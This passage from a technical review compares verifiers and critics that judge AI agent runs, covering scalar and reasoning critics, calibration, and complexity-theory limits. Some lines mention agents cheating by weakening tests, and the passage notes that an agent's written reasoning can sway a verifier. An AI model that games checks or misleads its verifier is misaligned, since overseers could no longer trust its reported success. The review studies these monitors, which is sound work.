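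For a judge that only answers YES or NO, AUROC is the average of the two recognition rates, because every pair of runs with the same answer counts as a tie. That gives 0.65 after fine-tuning and 0.75 after reinforcement learning. SWE-RM, the one-token verifier, started from a model of the same size and family, was trained on a similar number of runs, and reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. We can't rank the two verifiers from these figures, because they come from different agents and tasks. Hu and Chong took only one verdict per run. Averaging several verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues did, would give a graded score and probably a higher AUROC.

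The results vary with the source of the tasks. The final model's accuracy was 82% on runs from the SWE-smith collection and 78% on SWE-rebench, well above what always answering YES would achieve on either. On R2E-Gym it was 62%, below the 68% that always answering YES would achieve, and reinforcement learning lowered the share of failures the model recognised there from 64% to 52%. Hu and Chong suggest that the smaller amount of R2E-Gym data may be the cause.

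Their test set is also fairly close to the training data. The same agent produced all the runs, and the data was split by issue, so the verifier could have seen other runs from the same software project during training. Most importantly for comparing the two kinds of judge, Hu and Chong did not train a scalar critic or a one-token verifier on the same runs. They leave to future work both comparisons with other judges and a check of whether the written analyses are grounded in the runs. The 21-point improvement shows that training helped this model, but a one-pass judge trained on the same labels might have improved as much.

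### A finer score from an untrained judge

Many developers ask a strong general model to grade runs instead of training a judge. An ordinary judge of this kind outputs one whole number, so two runs often get the same grade. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench V2, such a judge gave both runs the same grade in 26.7% of the pairs where one had succeeded and the other had failed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July 2026 by Kwok and colleagues, avoids ties by using the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible grades.

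Suppose a judge grades two runs from 1 to 5. For run A it puts a probability of 0.5 on grade 5, 0.3 on grade 4 and 0.2 on grade 3. For run B it puts 0.5 on grade 5, 0.2 on grade 4 and 0.3 on grade 2. The most likely grade is 5 in both cases, so an ordinary judge reports a tie. The expected grades are 4.3 and 3.9, which favours A. The full formula also averages over C criteria and K repetitions:

R(τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g),

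where τ is the run, x the task, v_g a grade token and φ(v_g) its numerical value. The prompt shows the judge two runs side by side, asks it to analyse both, and has it grade each on a 20-point scale. For coding runs the three criteria are whether the run meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, each of these changes made it more likely that the successful run would get the higher score:

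| Change | Pairs in the right order, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 grade tokens | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repetitions | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From a single criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains overlap, so they do not add up to 10 points. Repeating the evaluation also helps an ordinary judge, whose tie rate fell to 5.5% over 16 evaluations. But one evaluation with expected grades was about as accurate as 16 with whole-number grades.

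A case study in the paper suggests where the information was lost. The agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent stopped waiting, made a copy of the database with added indexes, and ran the original query on that. It never compared the two queries on the real database, and its answer failed the hidden test. Gemini's written analysis mentioned this flaw but described it as minor. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, whole-number grades favoured the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected grades on the same scale favoured the successful run 69 times and the failed run 31 times. With 20 points, the split was 77 to 23. Rounding had hidden a preference that was usually, but not always, correct.

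Better reasoning also helps. Some closed models do not reveal their token probabilities, so the team had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it, together with both runs, before grading. A single evaluation of this kind ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.5 alone, with a stronger analysis but coarser whole-number grades, reached 74.9%. Gemini alone, with a weaker analysis but finer expected grades, reached 74.7%. Part of the roughly five-point gain may come from having two models look at each pair.

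When the framework chose between whole attempts, the improvements were modest. On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing from five attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose from three attempts, each by a different model, and reached 78.2%. The models averaged 76.1% and the best solved 76.8%, so selection gained 1.4 points over using the best model alone. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated patient records, the share rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

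The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of attempts. The framework therefore starts with a round in which each attempt appears once first and once second in the prompt, which cancels any preference for one position. It then compares the other attempts only with the leaders from that round. With 20 attempts per task and five leaders, this cut the number of comparisons from 13,111 to 6,609 and the share of tasks solved from 67.4% to 66.3%. Single attempts solved 52.6%.

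### Why accuracy on pairs is not a chance of success

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also compares its method with reward models trained for the task. The test used 500 pairs of videos from RoboRewardBench, each showing robots following the same instruction, with one making more progress. Using the paper's method, Qwen 3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model with no training specific to the task, picked the better video in 87.4% of pairs. RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, was right in 81.4%, and Robometer-4B, trained on about a million comparisons, in 78.8%. When the same Qwen model was used as an ordinary judge giving whole-number grades, it scored 70.8%, below both reward models.

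The 87.4% depends on model size and repeated evaluation as well as the scoring method. Qwen 3.6 is more than four times the size of RoboReward-8B, and the figure uses scores averaged over eight evaluations. With one evaluation it was 81.5%, level with RoboReward-8B. Both models answer with a grade, so the comparison doesn't test a generative verifier against a value head. When the team used RoboReward-8B's expected grade, averaged over eight evaluations, its mean error against human grades fell from 1.11 to 0.72. Some of the advantage therefore comes from how the score is read from the judge's output, and trained judges can benefit from the same method.

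The larger difficulty in using these results to decide on a handover is that they come from comparing pairs of runs. Like a Bradley-Terry critic, the judge can rank two runs correctly even when both failed. For example, a robot that moves a cup halfway to the shelf has made more progress than one that never picks it up. The judge also grades each run while seeing the other, so a mediocre run may get a higher grade beside a terrible one than beside a good one. An agent at work usually has no second run for comparison.

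The framework's preference probabilities are not calibrated even for pairs. It rescales each expected grade to lie between 0 and 1 and then computes

P(A beats B) = σ(R_A − R_B).

The difference can be at most 1, so this probability can never exceed σ(1) = 0.73. To be calibrated, a verifier that orders 87.4% of pairs correctly would have to assign higher probabilities than that. This limit does little harm in a tournament, which only needs a winner. The paper describes its finer scores as "better-calibrated", but its evidence is a signal-to-noise ratio, which rose from 0.775 to 0.799 as the scale became finer. This ratio is the average score gap between successful and failed runs, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. Halving every score would change neither this ratio nor AUROC, so both measure separation rather than calibration.

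The team also scored runs in progress, assuming that a rising score would mean the agent was getting closer to its goal. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. Because scores tend to rise in failed runs too, a rising score is weak evidence that the agent is heading toward success, although the level of the score may still differ between successful and failed runs.

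### Verifiers that look for evidence

A judge may reason carefully and still lack a fact it needs. The Django fix changes the same pattern in two places. Suppose an agent corrects one and never opens the part of the file containing the other. Its record would not show the omission, but a verifier that can search the project would find the second occurrence with one command. Several recent verifiers can run such searches or do their own calculations.

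Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, separate the search from the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project for up to 30 turns and writes a checklist for the issue, usually with about 20 items. The items cover the extent of the edits, the requirements in the issue, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and behaviour when the code runs. Each has a weight w_i from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a candidate patch and marks each item as met (s_i = 1) or not (s_i = 0), and the score is

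S = Σ_i w_i s_i / Σ_i w_i.

The search makes the checklist items more specific. For one issue about how documentation displays keyboard keys, the checklist written with access to the project named the class and file to change, while the one written from the issue text alone asked only for a change to whichever file generated the HTML.

The scores had an AUROC of 0.886 against the tests on patches by Qwen3-32B. Each score is the share of a weighted checklist that the patch satisfies, so failed patches often scored 0.4 to 0.5 even though their chance of being right was far below 40%. The checklists can also be too strict. The human developers' fixes, all of which pass the tests, scored 0.82 on average. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The rest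 were redundant, too prescriptive or at odds with the issue.

The verifier in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 9-billion-parameter model to gather evidence before it judges a patch. The model reads the issue and a correct reference patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or which other code might break. A separate copy of the model investigates each question by searching the project's files, without running the project's code. The verifier then reads the answers and the candidate patch and, like other one-token verifiers, outputs a single 0 or 1, with the score taken from the probabilities of those two tokens.

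On 500 patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, half of them correct, Zeng and colleagues' verifier had an AUROC of 0.810. The best of four other trained verifiers, from DeepSWE, reached 0.667, and GPT-5.4, which was also given the reference patch, reached 0.759. One correct patch fixed a colour setting in the plotting library matplotlib with code that looked quite different from the reference. DeepSWE's verifier scored it 0.035, while Zeng and colleagues' verifier confirmed that the change covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996. The patch passed its tests. An agent trained with Zeng and colleagues' verifier as the reward solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 62.4% reached when the reward came from running real tests.

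Both verifiers judge the final patch and ignore the rest of the trajectory, so neither can judge a run before there is a patch. Raghavendra and colleagues left the trajectory out because earlier work had found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a verifier. Zeng and colleagues' verifier also needs a correct solution, which is available when training an agent on solved issues but not in everyday use, where the agent is run to find one.

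*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. One agent follows a solution from the problem to the answer and checks that each step is justified. Another starts from the answer and checks that it meets every condition in the problem. Either can run up to three short Python programs per check. The score is the average probability the two agents give to the answer "True". The team trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to act as both agents, first on 15,000 example checks and then by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more.

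Their headline result is a 25.2-point lead over a one-pass reward model on MATH500, a set of competition problems (79.0% against 53.8% when choosing from 128 solutions). That reward model was trained on general preferences between responses, a poor match for the task. A fairer comparison is with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a one-pass model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. It reached 70.2% on MATH500 and beat the new verifier on GSM8K (95.4% against 93.3%). Even the 4-billion-parameter model that the team started from scored 72.4% on MATH500 when simply prompted to check solutions.

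### How much comes from the evidence

All three projects also tested their verifiers without the search or the tools. The table sets those results between a simpler judge and the full method:

| Verifier and test | Simpler judge | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Rubrics, best of 16 patches by Qwen3-32B | 37.1% | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics, best of 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
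| Dockerless, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified | 0.667 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| AgentV-RL, best of 128 solutions on MATH500 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| AgentV-RL, best of 128 solutions on Gaokao2023 | 51.9% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

In the first two rows, the simpler judge is a prompted model that scores the patch directly. In the third row it is DeepSWE's verifier, and in the last two it is the untrained base model. Gaokao2023 is another set of math problems.

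Evidence improved the result in every row, by 1.4 to 4.0 points, counting 0.01 of AUROC as a point. Its share of the total gain varies much more. For Qwen3-32B's patches, a checklist written without access to the project was no better than asking GPT-5 for a score, so the whole gain came from the search. For Qwen3-Coder's patches, the search accounted for about a third of the gain. Raghavendra and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 2.2 points for each best-of-16 result on those patches, so the 1.4-point difference could well be chance.

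In Zeng and colleagues' case, the evidence accounts for only 2.7 of the 14.3 points. Reasoning cannot explain the other 11.6, because their verifier writes nothing before its one-token verdict when it has no questions to investigate. The reference patch is a likely cause, since seeing a correct fix makes it easier to judge another. The paper does not report whether the competing trained models also received the patch. The verifier's newer base model and different training data may also have contributed. The 2.7 points are uncertain, because the AUROC fell to 0.796 with six questions and rose again to 0.803 with eight. They may also overstate the value of the search, since the model had learned to judge with evidence but was compared against itself without any.

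*AgentV-RL* offers the best evidence that structured reasoning helps without tools. Its full verifier beat the base model by 6.6 points on MATH500 and 5.5 on Gaokao2023, and a version without Python beat it by 5.0 and 3.1. But when choosing from 32 Gaokao2023 solutions instead of 128, the version without Python did no better than the base model, so all of the gain came from adding Python. The gains may also partly reflect length, since the full verifier writes about 8,300 tokens per solution and the base model about 2,600. A fairer comparison would have the base model write a similar amount by averaging several critiques.

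The closest test of a reasoning verifier against a one-token verifier on coding tasks is again by Raghavendra and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in two ways. One version learned from 4,696 patches with test results to answer YES or NO. The other learned from 2,000 examples by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explore a project and write a checklist. The checklist version selected better patches, but it also had access to the project, learned from a stronger model's work, and needed another model to mark each patch against the checklist, so its advantage cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

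## Whether reasoning improves the estimate

Most of the reasoning verifiers described so far beat judges that had weaker teachers, less evidence or different training data, so their results do not isolate the effect of writing an analysis. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan et al., April 2026) comes closer. It gives a theoretical reason why writing an analysis should help, and it compares scalar critics with reasoning critics that start from the same base models and forecast the success of the same solver. Its method is called GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic).

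### Why one pass might not be enough

Suppose an agent starts a build script with 500 steps. A settings file switches the first few steps on or off, and each later step runs only if at least one of two named earlier steps was skipped. To find out whether the last step will run, one can go down the list and write "ran" or "skipped" beside each step, since each entry depends on only two earlier ones. Answering without working through the list is much harder, because the last step may depend on a chain of hundreds of earlier steps.

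Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. The build script problem is in P and is also P-complete, which means that one can efficiently translate every other problem in P into a problem of this kind. A shortcut for build scripts would therefore speed up the solution of every problem in P.

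The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a shallow circuit can solve. The circuit is made of layers of simple gates, each of which switches on if enough of its inputs are active. A longer input may require more gates, but the number of layers must stay the same. Such circuits are good at work that splits into many small jobs done at once, such as taking a majority vote, sorting a list or adding long numbers. Most researchers believe that these circuits cannot solve P-complete problems, but no one has proved it.

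A transformer, the type of network behind language models, also has a fixed number of layers, however long the text it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers in one pass and stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such model can answer the build-script question for scripts of every length. A larger model has the same limit because its depth is still fixed.

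Writing removes the limit because the tokens a model writes become part of its input. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so a model that writes 500 lines gets at least 500 more rounds of computation. Transformers that can write a number of tokens polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems in P.

The link to critics comes from Feng and Zhong, who constructed a family of decision problems in which computing the value of a state (the expected reward from there on) is P-complete. Shan and colleagues conclude that scalar critics may do badly partly because they cannot represent the function they are supposed to learn. They predict that making the critics larger will help little.

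### How far the argument reaches

The theorem shows that some tasks have value functions that are very hard to compute, but not that software repair or customer service is among them. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a one-pass model that handles every script of up to 500 steps. And its hard value function is that of the best possible agent, whereas a handover decision depends on the actual agent's success rate. An actual agent's success can also be hard to predict, however. If the agent simply runs the build script and succeeds only when the last step runs, forecasting its success requires working through the script.

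Reasoning overcomes the limit only if it is long enough. The critics in GenAC wrote about 300 tokens on average and at most 1,024, which leaves little room to go through 500 steps one by one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and their critics.

The argument applies to one-token verifiers such as SWE-RM as much as to value heads, since both produce their score in a single pass.

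The theory also applies less strongly to finished trajectories. If the log already lists which steps ran, the sequential work is done, and a judge only has to check each entry against the two earlier ones it depends on. It can check all the entries at once. A prefix is missing the later entries, so in theory reasoning should help more with forecasting outcomes than with judging finished runs.

### Critics of five sizes

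Shan and colleagues froze one solver, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics to predict how often it would succeed from a given point in a mathematics solution. To test the critics, they took one solution to each of 1,024 problems and cut it at natural breaks, which gave 14,190 partial solutions. The solver completed each partial solution 16 times, and the share of correct answers served as its true success rate. The error is the mean squared difference between that share and the critic's estimate. Sixteen attempts remove most of the luck in a single outcome, but the remaining sampling noise alone adds about 0.016 to the error for a partial solution with a true success rate of 0.5.

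Both kinds of critic started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the team trained every combination with ten random seeds. The scalar critics had a new value head and learned by squared error on the outcome. The reasoning critics wrote an analysis followed by a whole number from 0 to 10, and dividing that number by 10 gave the estimate v. They first imitated analyses by OpenAI's GPT-5, then learned by reinforcement learning with the reward

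R = 1 − (r − v)²,

where r is 1 if the solver's answer was correct and 0 if it was not. This reward is 1 minus the squared error, so both kinds of critic had the same target.

The scalar critics had about the same average error at every model size, and their errors varied sharply between seeds. The reasoning critics had a lower error at every size, and their error fell steadily as the models grew and varied much less between seeds.

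The scalar critics' flat error fits the theory's prediction, but the theory does not explain why the error varies between seeds. A limit on what a network can represent is the same for every seed. If one training run ends with a much larger error than another, the worse run has fallen short of what the network could have learned. At least part of the scalar critics' difficulty must therefore come from training.

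The reasoning critics differed from the scalar critics in more than writing an analysis. They were trained on GPT-5's text and with reinforcement learning, and their prompt described the solver, while the scalar critics were given only the problem and the partial solution. But the team tuned the learning rate and the number of training steps for the scalar critics at each size and used one fixed setting for the reasoning critics, so the extra tuning should have favoured the scalar critics. The most important missing comparison is again with a one-token verifier trained on the same data, which would separate the effect of writing from that of the output layer.

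### Ranking and unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the critics could rank possible next steps within a single problem. For each of 1,024 problems, the solver wrote several candidate passages and completed each of them 32 times. The table gives the share of problems on which the critic's favourite was the candidate with the highest success rate:

| Candidates | Guessing | Scalar critic | Reasoning critic |
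|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Recognising hard problems does not help a critic on the ranking test, just as it does not help with AUROC within tasks. The ranking test is therefore better evidence than the average error that the reasoning critic responds to the content of a step. The critic still missed the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. Some of those misses are probably harmless, because several candidates may have nearly the same success rate.

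In one example, a solver had to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The reasoning critic gave an estimate of 0.6 while the solution was still correct. When the solver then wrongly dismissed a valid answer, the critic identified the mistake and lowered its estimate to 0.1. The scalar critic's estimates on the same solution were misleading.

The team also tested the trained critics on other sets of problems, without further training:

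| Problems | Shift from the training data | Scalar critic's error | Reasoning critic's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 49% |

These are squared errors, so the typical errors differ by smaller percentages. On familiar problems, the square root of the error is 0.26 for the scalar critic and 0.23 for the reasoning critic. On AIME, the corresponding values are 0.23 and 0.16.

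The error did not consistently grow with the shift from the training data. Both critics did worst on MATH-500, where the shift is mild, and better on AIME than on the problems they had trained on. Differences in the base rate may explain this. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same base model's success rate at 8% on AIME 2024 and 54% on MATH-500, compared with the 29% given in GenAC's prompt. A critic that had mostly learned the average success rate in its training data would guess too low on MATH-500 and, by a smaller margin, too high on AIME.

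The reasoning critic's prompt includes the solver's average success rate "on the dataset", and the paper does not say whether the team changed that number for each test set. If they did, the reasoning critic had help adjusting to the new base rate that the scalar critic lacked. The AIME result also rests on only 30 problems, with 30 solutions to each. All four tests used the same model as the solver, so the results cover new problems but not a new agent or unfamiliar agent trajectories.

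### Knowing which model will continue

GPT-5 is a much stronger mathematician than the solver, yet it was a poor forecaster when Shan and colleagues simply prompted it for an estimate. They tested several critics with and without a description of the solver in the prompt:

| Critic | Error with the description | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
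| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on GPT-5's analyses | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained Qwen model had an error above 0.25, which is worse than a critic could do by always answering 5 out of 10. Training it to imitate GPT-5 brought its error close to GPT-5's, but only training on the solver's actual results brought it well below that. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage still reached an error of 0.056, so GPT-5's text contributed little to the accuracy. Its main effect was to keep the analyses at a steady length.

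GPT-5 did badly because the right estimate depends on which model will continue the solution. GPT-5 may be able to finish a partial solution itself, but without examples of the solver's work, it has to guess how often an 8-billion-parameter base model would find the next difficult step.

The description in the prompt supplies some of the missing knowledge by giving the solver's size and average success rate. It also includes an instruction to infer the solver's abilities from the partial solution before estimating. Adding the description reduced GPT-5's error by 21% and the trained critic's by 12%. The trained critic gained less because it had already learned from many of the solver's results. Still, its error fell by 0.007, about half of its 0.0135 lead over the scalar critic on familiar problems.

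The solver's success rate keeps rising during training, so the team keeps updating the average in the prompt. A developer who replaced one agent with another could likewise edit the description instead of retraining the critic. But the error measurements cover only one solver, so they do not show whether the critic would adjust by the right amount when told about a different one.

Better estimates led to a small gain in training. In the single reported run with the reasoning critic, the solver averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% over three runs with a scalar critic. Each training step with the reasoning critic took about twice the compute. The gain came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four, the two methods scored within about half a point of each other.

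### Whether better training could fix scalar critics

Research published since April suggests that scalar critics can improve without writing anything. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, attribute much of the difficulty to the training data and to the new value head. When their 35-billion-parameter solver started training, only 5.0% of its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. A critic trained on such responses could easily learn that length means failure. The team added responses from solvers of different strengths, including a later version that was correct 61.8% of the time at that length, and the critic's early predictions improved. (The amount of data also differed between the two critics.)

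The value head caused a separate problem. The gradient determines how each update changes the weights. During the first ten updates, over 99% of the squared gradient came from the value head, which has only 2,048 weights. Starting the head with smaller weights reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. This kind of instability might also explain why Shan and colleagues saw large differences between seeds, since each seed gives the value head different starting weights.

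With these changes, scalar critics improved the training of solvers with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. At the largest size, the average benchmark score was 87.3%, compared with 85.1% for a method without a critic, so scalar critics can be useful at a very large scale. But Shen and colleagues did not train a reasoning critic for comparison, and the solver's improvement does not measure how the critic's error changes with size.

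Wang and colleagues examined whether a scalar critic's estimate moves in the right direction as a solution progresses. In one example, the solver went from a correct equation to the false claim that the equation had only one solution. The solver's chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. Over many such intervals, standard scalar critics got the direction right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

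Their remedy uses log-odds, log(V / (1 − V)), where V is the probability of success. By Bayes' rule, writing a new token a changes the log-odds by

log P(a | success) − log P(a | failure),

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. A step that is three times as common in solutions that will succeed as in ones that will fail therefore raises V from 0.5 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues have the critic output a change at every token and add the changes up, instead of estimating each V from scratch. With the same solver and the same loss, this raised the accuracy on direction from 50.7% to 52.7%. Solvers trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on mathematics than with the standard one.

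Adding numbers is a TC⁰ computation, so the new critic improved while staying within the complexity class that supposedly limits scalar critics. That limit therefore cannot be the only reason they are weak. But 52.7% is still close to chance, so reasoning could improve the estimate considerably.

A critic can also give its score as text without first writing an analysis. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, trained a 4-billion-parameter solver to act as its own critic and answer with a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The resulting solver scored up to 20.6% on olympiad proofs, compared with 18.5% for a solver trained without a critic. The team used the critic's number only for problems on which its recent error had been small, and learning stalled when they removed this check. The critic was more accurate when its prompt contained a correct solution, just as GenAC's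 critic was more accurate when given a description of the solver. Wen and colleagues did not compare their critic with a value head or with a critic that reasons first.

### Evidence from agent tasks

GenAC covers mathematics, where the solver receives no results from an environment. The evidence from agents is less direct. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated store WebShop, using scalar critics of different depths. Agents trained with a two-layer critic succeeded more often than those trained with the full 28-layer critic. If too little sequential computation were the critic's main limitation on these tasks, removing 26 layers should have made it less useful.

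This result is evidence against a simple reading of the theory, that more computation always gives a better critic. It does not contradict the theorem, because both depths are fixed. Chen and colleagues did not test a critic that reasons, and they measured the agents' success rather than the critics' error. A shallow critic may also be easier to train, even if a deep one could represent more.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used reasoning models on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench (*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*). At each turn the agent proposed four or eight actions, and a second model reasoned about them and picked one to execute. This improved accuracy by 5–10%, even though the second model had no training for the task. The second model only has to rank the actions, so it does not need an estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

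The selectors were also much better at the tasks than the agents they helped. Alone, they solved about 82% and 88% of the tasks, while the agents solved about 47% and 73%. A selector that already knows what to do can pick the action it would have taken, so the gain may come as much from its skill at the task as from its reasoning about the candidates. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a scalar critic in the same role.

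Critics that give advice offer the clearest parallel to GPT-5's poor forecasts. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to advise an agent mid-task, rewarding the critic when the agent went on to succeed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the agent used to train the critic succeeded 21.6% of the time without advice. Its success rate rose to 29.1% with advice from Kimi K3, a far larger model that they only prompted, and to 46.9% with advice from the trained critic.

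The most useful advice depended on the agent. On web-research questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop too early and gained most from suggestions for further searches. A 27-billion-parameter agent tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and gained most from being told to answer. The critic also improved the MuSiQue results of three larger models it had never trained with, so what it learned was not specific to one agent. Polezhaev and colleagues caution that they have not shown written feedback to be better than scalar scores, which would require comparing the two with the same inference procedure and compute.

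## Which scores can be read as probabilities

A rule such as "hand over when the chance of success falls below 80%" works only if about 80% of the runs scored 0.8 succeed. Judges produce this number in five main ways. A value head can learn it from outcomes, and a ranking head can give a score that someone later converts to a probability. A language model can give the probability of a YES token or write down a percentage. A reasoning verifier can judge the run several times and give the share of YES verdicts as the score. All five can be badly calibrated, for different reasons.

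### Scores from a single pass

Scores from a value head trained on outcomes or a one-token verifier are the best candidates to be read as probabilities, because both models learn to match the success rate of similar runs in their training data. That dependence on the training data is probably why Shum and colleagues saw ECE rise from 0.080 to 0.349 when they trained on fewer successes, while AUROC hardly changed.

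A ranking head's scores have no fixed scale, but one can later fit a curve that maps them to success rates. The curve will fit badly if the scores shift from task to task, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent such shifts.

Even reading a YES probability takes some care, because a model can express the same verdict with several tokens, such as "YES", "Yes" and "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds them up:

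p(YES) = Σ_{v in V_YES} q(v) / (Σ_{v in V_YES} q(v) + Σ_{v in V_NO} q(v)),

where q(v) is the probability of token v and V_YES and V_NO are the sets of tokens that count as each verdict. Suppose a model puts 0.4 on "YES", 0.2 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "NO". Counting only the capitalised forms gives 0.57, and counting all three gives 0.67. Some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens, so if no form of NO is among them, the score comes out as exactly 1. Taking the verdict alone loses much more, because 0.55 and 0.99 both become YES.

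### What written reasoning does to the final token

A reasoning verifier also ends with a verdict token, and it is tempting to read that token's probability in the same way. Let x be the run and z the analysis that the judge writes. The judge's overall probability of answering YES is

P(YES | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(YES | x, z).

If every analysis reaches a clear conclusion, the last factor is close to 0 or 1, and nearly all of the judge's uncertainty is in the first factor, which analysis it writes. A judge that would approve a run in 70% of its analyses gives a final-token probability near 1 after those analyses and near 0 after the rest, so the probability from a single analysis is rarely close to 0.7.

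Measurements in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) fit this account. The paper studied judges that check factual claims against evidence and write their reasoning before choosing one of four verdicts. Across 279 responses from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge wrongly took a side when the evidence was mixed, and the correct label, "conflicting", was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

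Xu also compared these verdicts with those of the same model on another hosting service. The prompt was identical and both services always chose the most likely next token, but the verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims. Since changing the host can reverse more than a fifth of the verdicts, a probability above 0.9999 does not measure how reliable a verdict is.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, examined the cause using models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence signal by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures:

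| Signal | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked separately whether the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.345 | 0.684 |

Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 70% but made its answer-token probability half as useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probability went up whether the answer was right or wrong. Welch and colleagues then took reasoning that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and measured the probability again. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, masking the answer raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So the answer token was probable largely because the model had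 already written the answer in its reasoning.

Agreement among samples was not always better. Its ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. These models were answering questions, not judging agents, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a trajectory verifier.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same tendency. In its account, a model picks a hypothesis at the start and then writes text that fits it. If stated confidence grows with the consistency of that text, more reasoning raises confidence while the chance of being right stays fixed. The argument assumes that the model never switches hypotheses, which removes the main reason for letting it reason. In the experiments by Welch and colleagues, longer reasoning also went with lower confidence, probably because harder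 questions need more of it. Within a single piece of reasoning, though, confidence rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

The effect was already known, and it is not always complete. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's grades from a standard deviation of 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* also got useful information from grade probabilities after a written analysis. An analysis may settle whether a run succeeded but leave open whether it deserves 14 or 15 out of 20.

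### Counting verdicts

One remedy is to have the judge write K analyses and use the share that end in YES as the score. This share can take only K + 1 values. With four analyses, these are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 requires all four to end in YES.

Sampling also adds noise. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability 0.7 and that the judge approves it in 70% of its analyses. The expected Brier score is

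0.21 + 0.21/K,

where the first term is the luck in the outcome and the second is the luck in the sampling. One verdict scores 0.42, four score 0.26 and ten score 0.23. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples.

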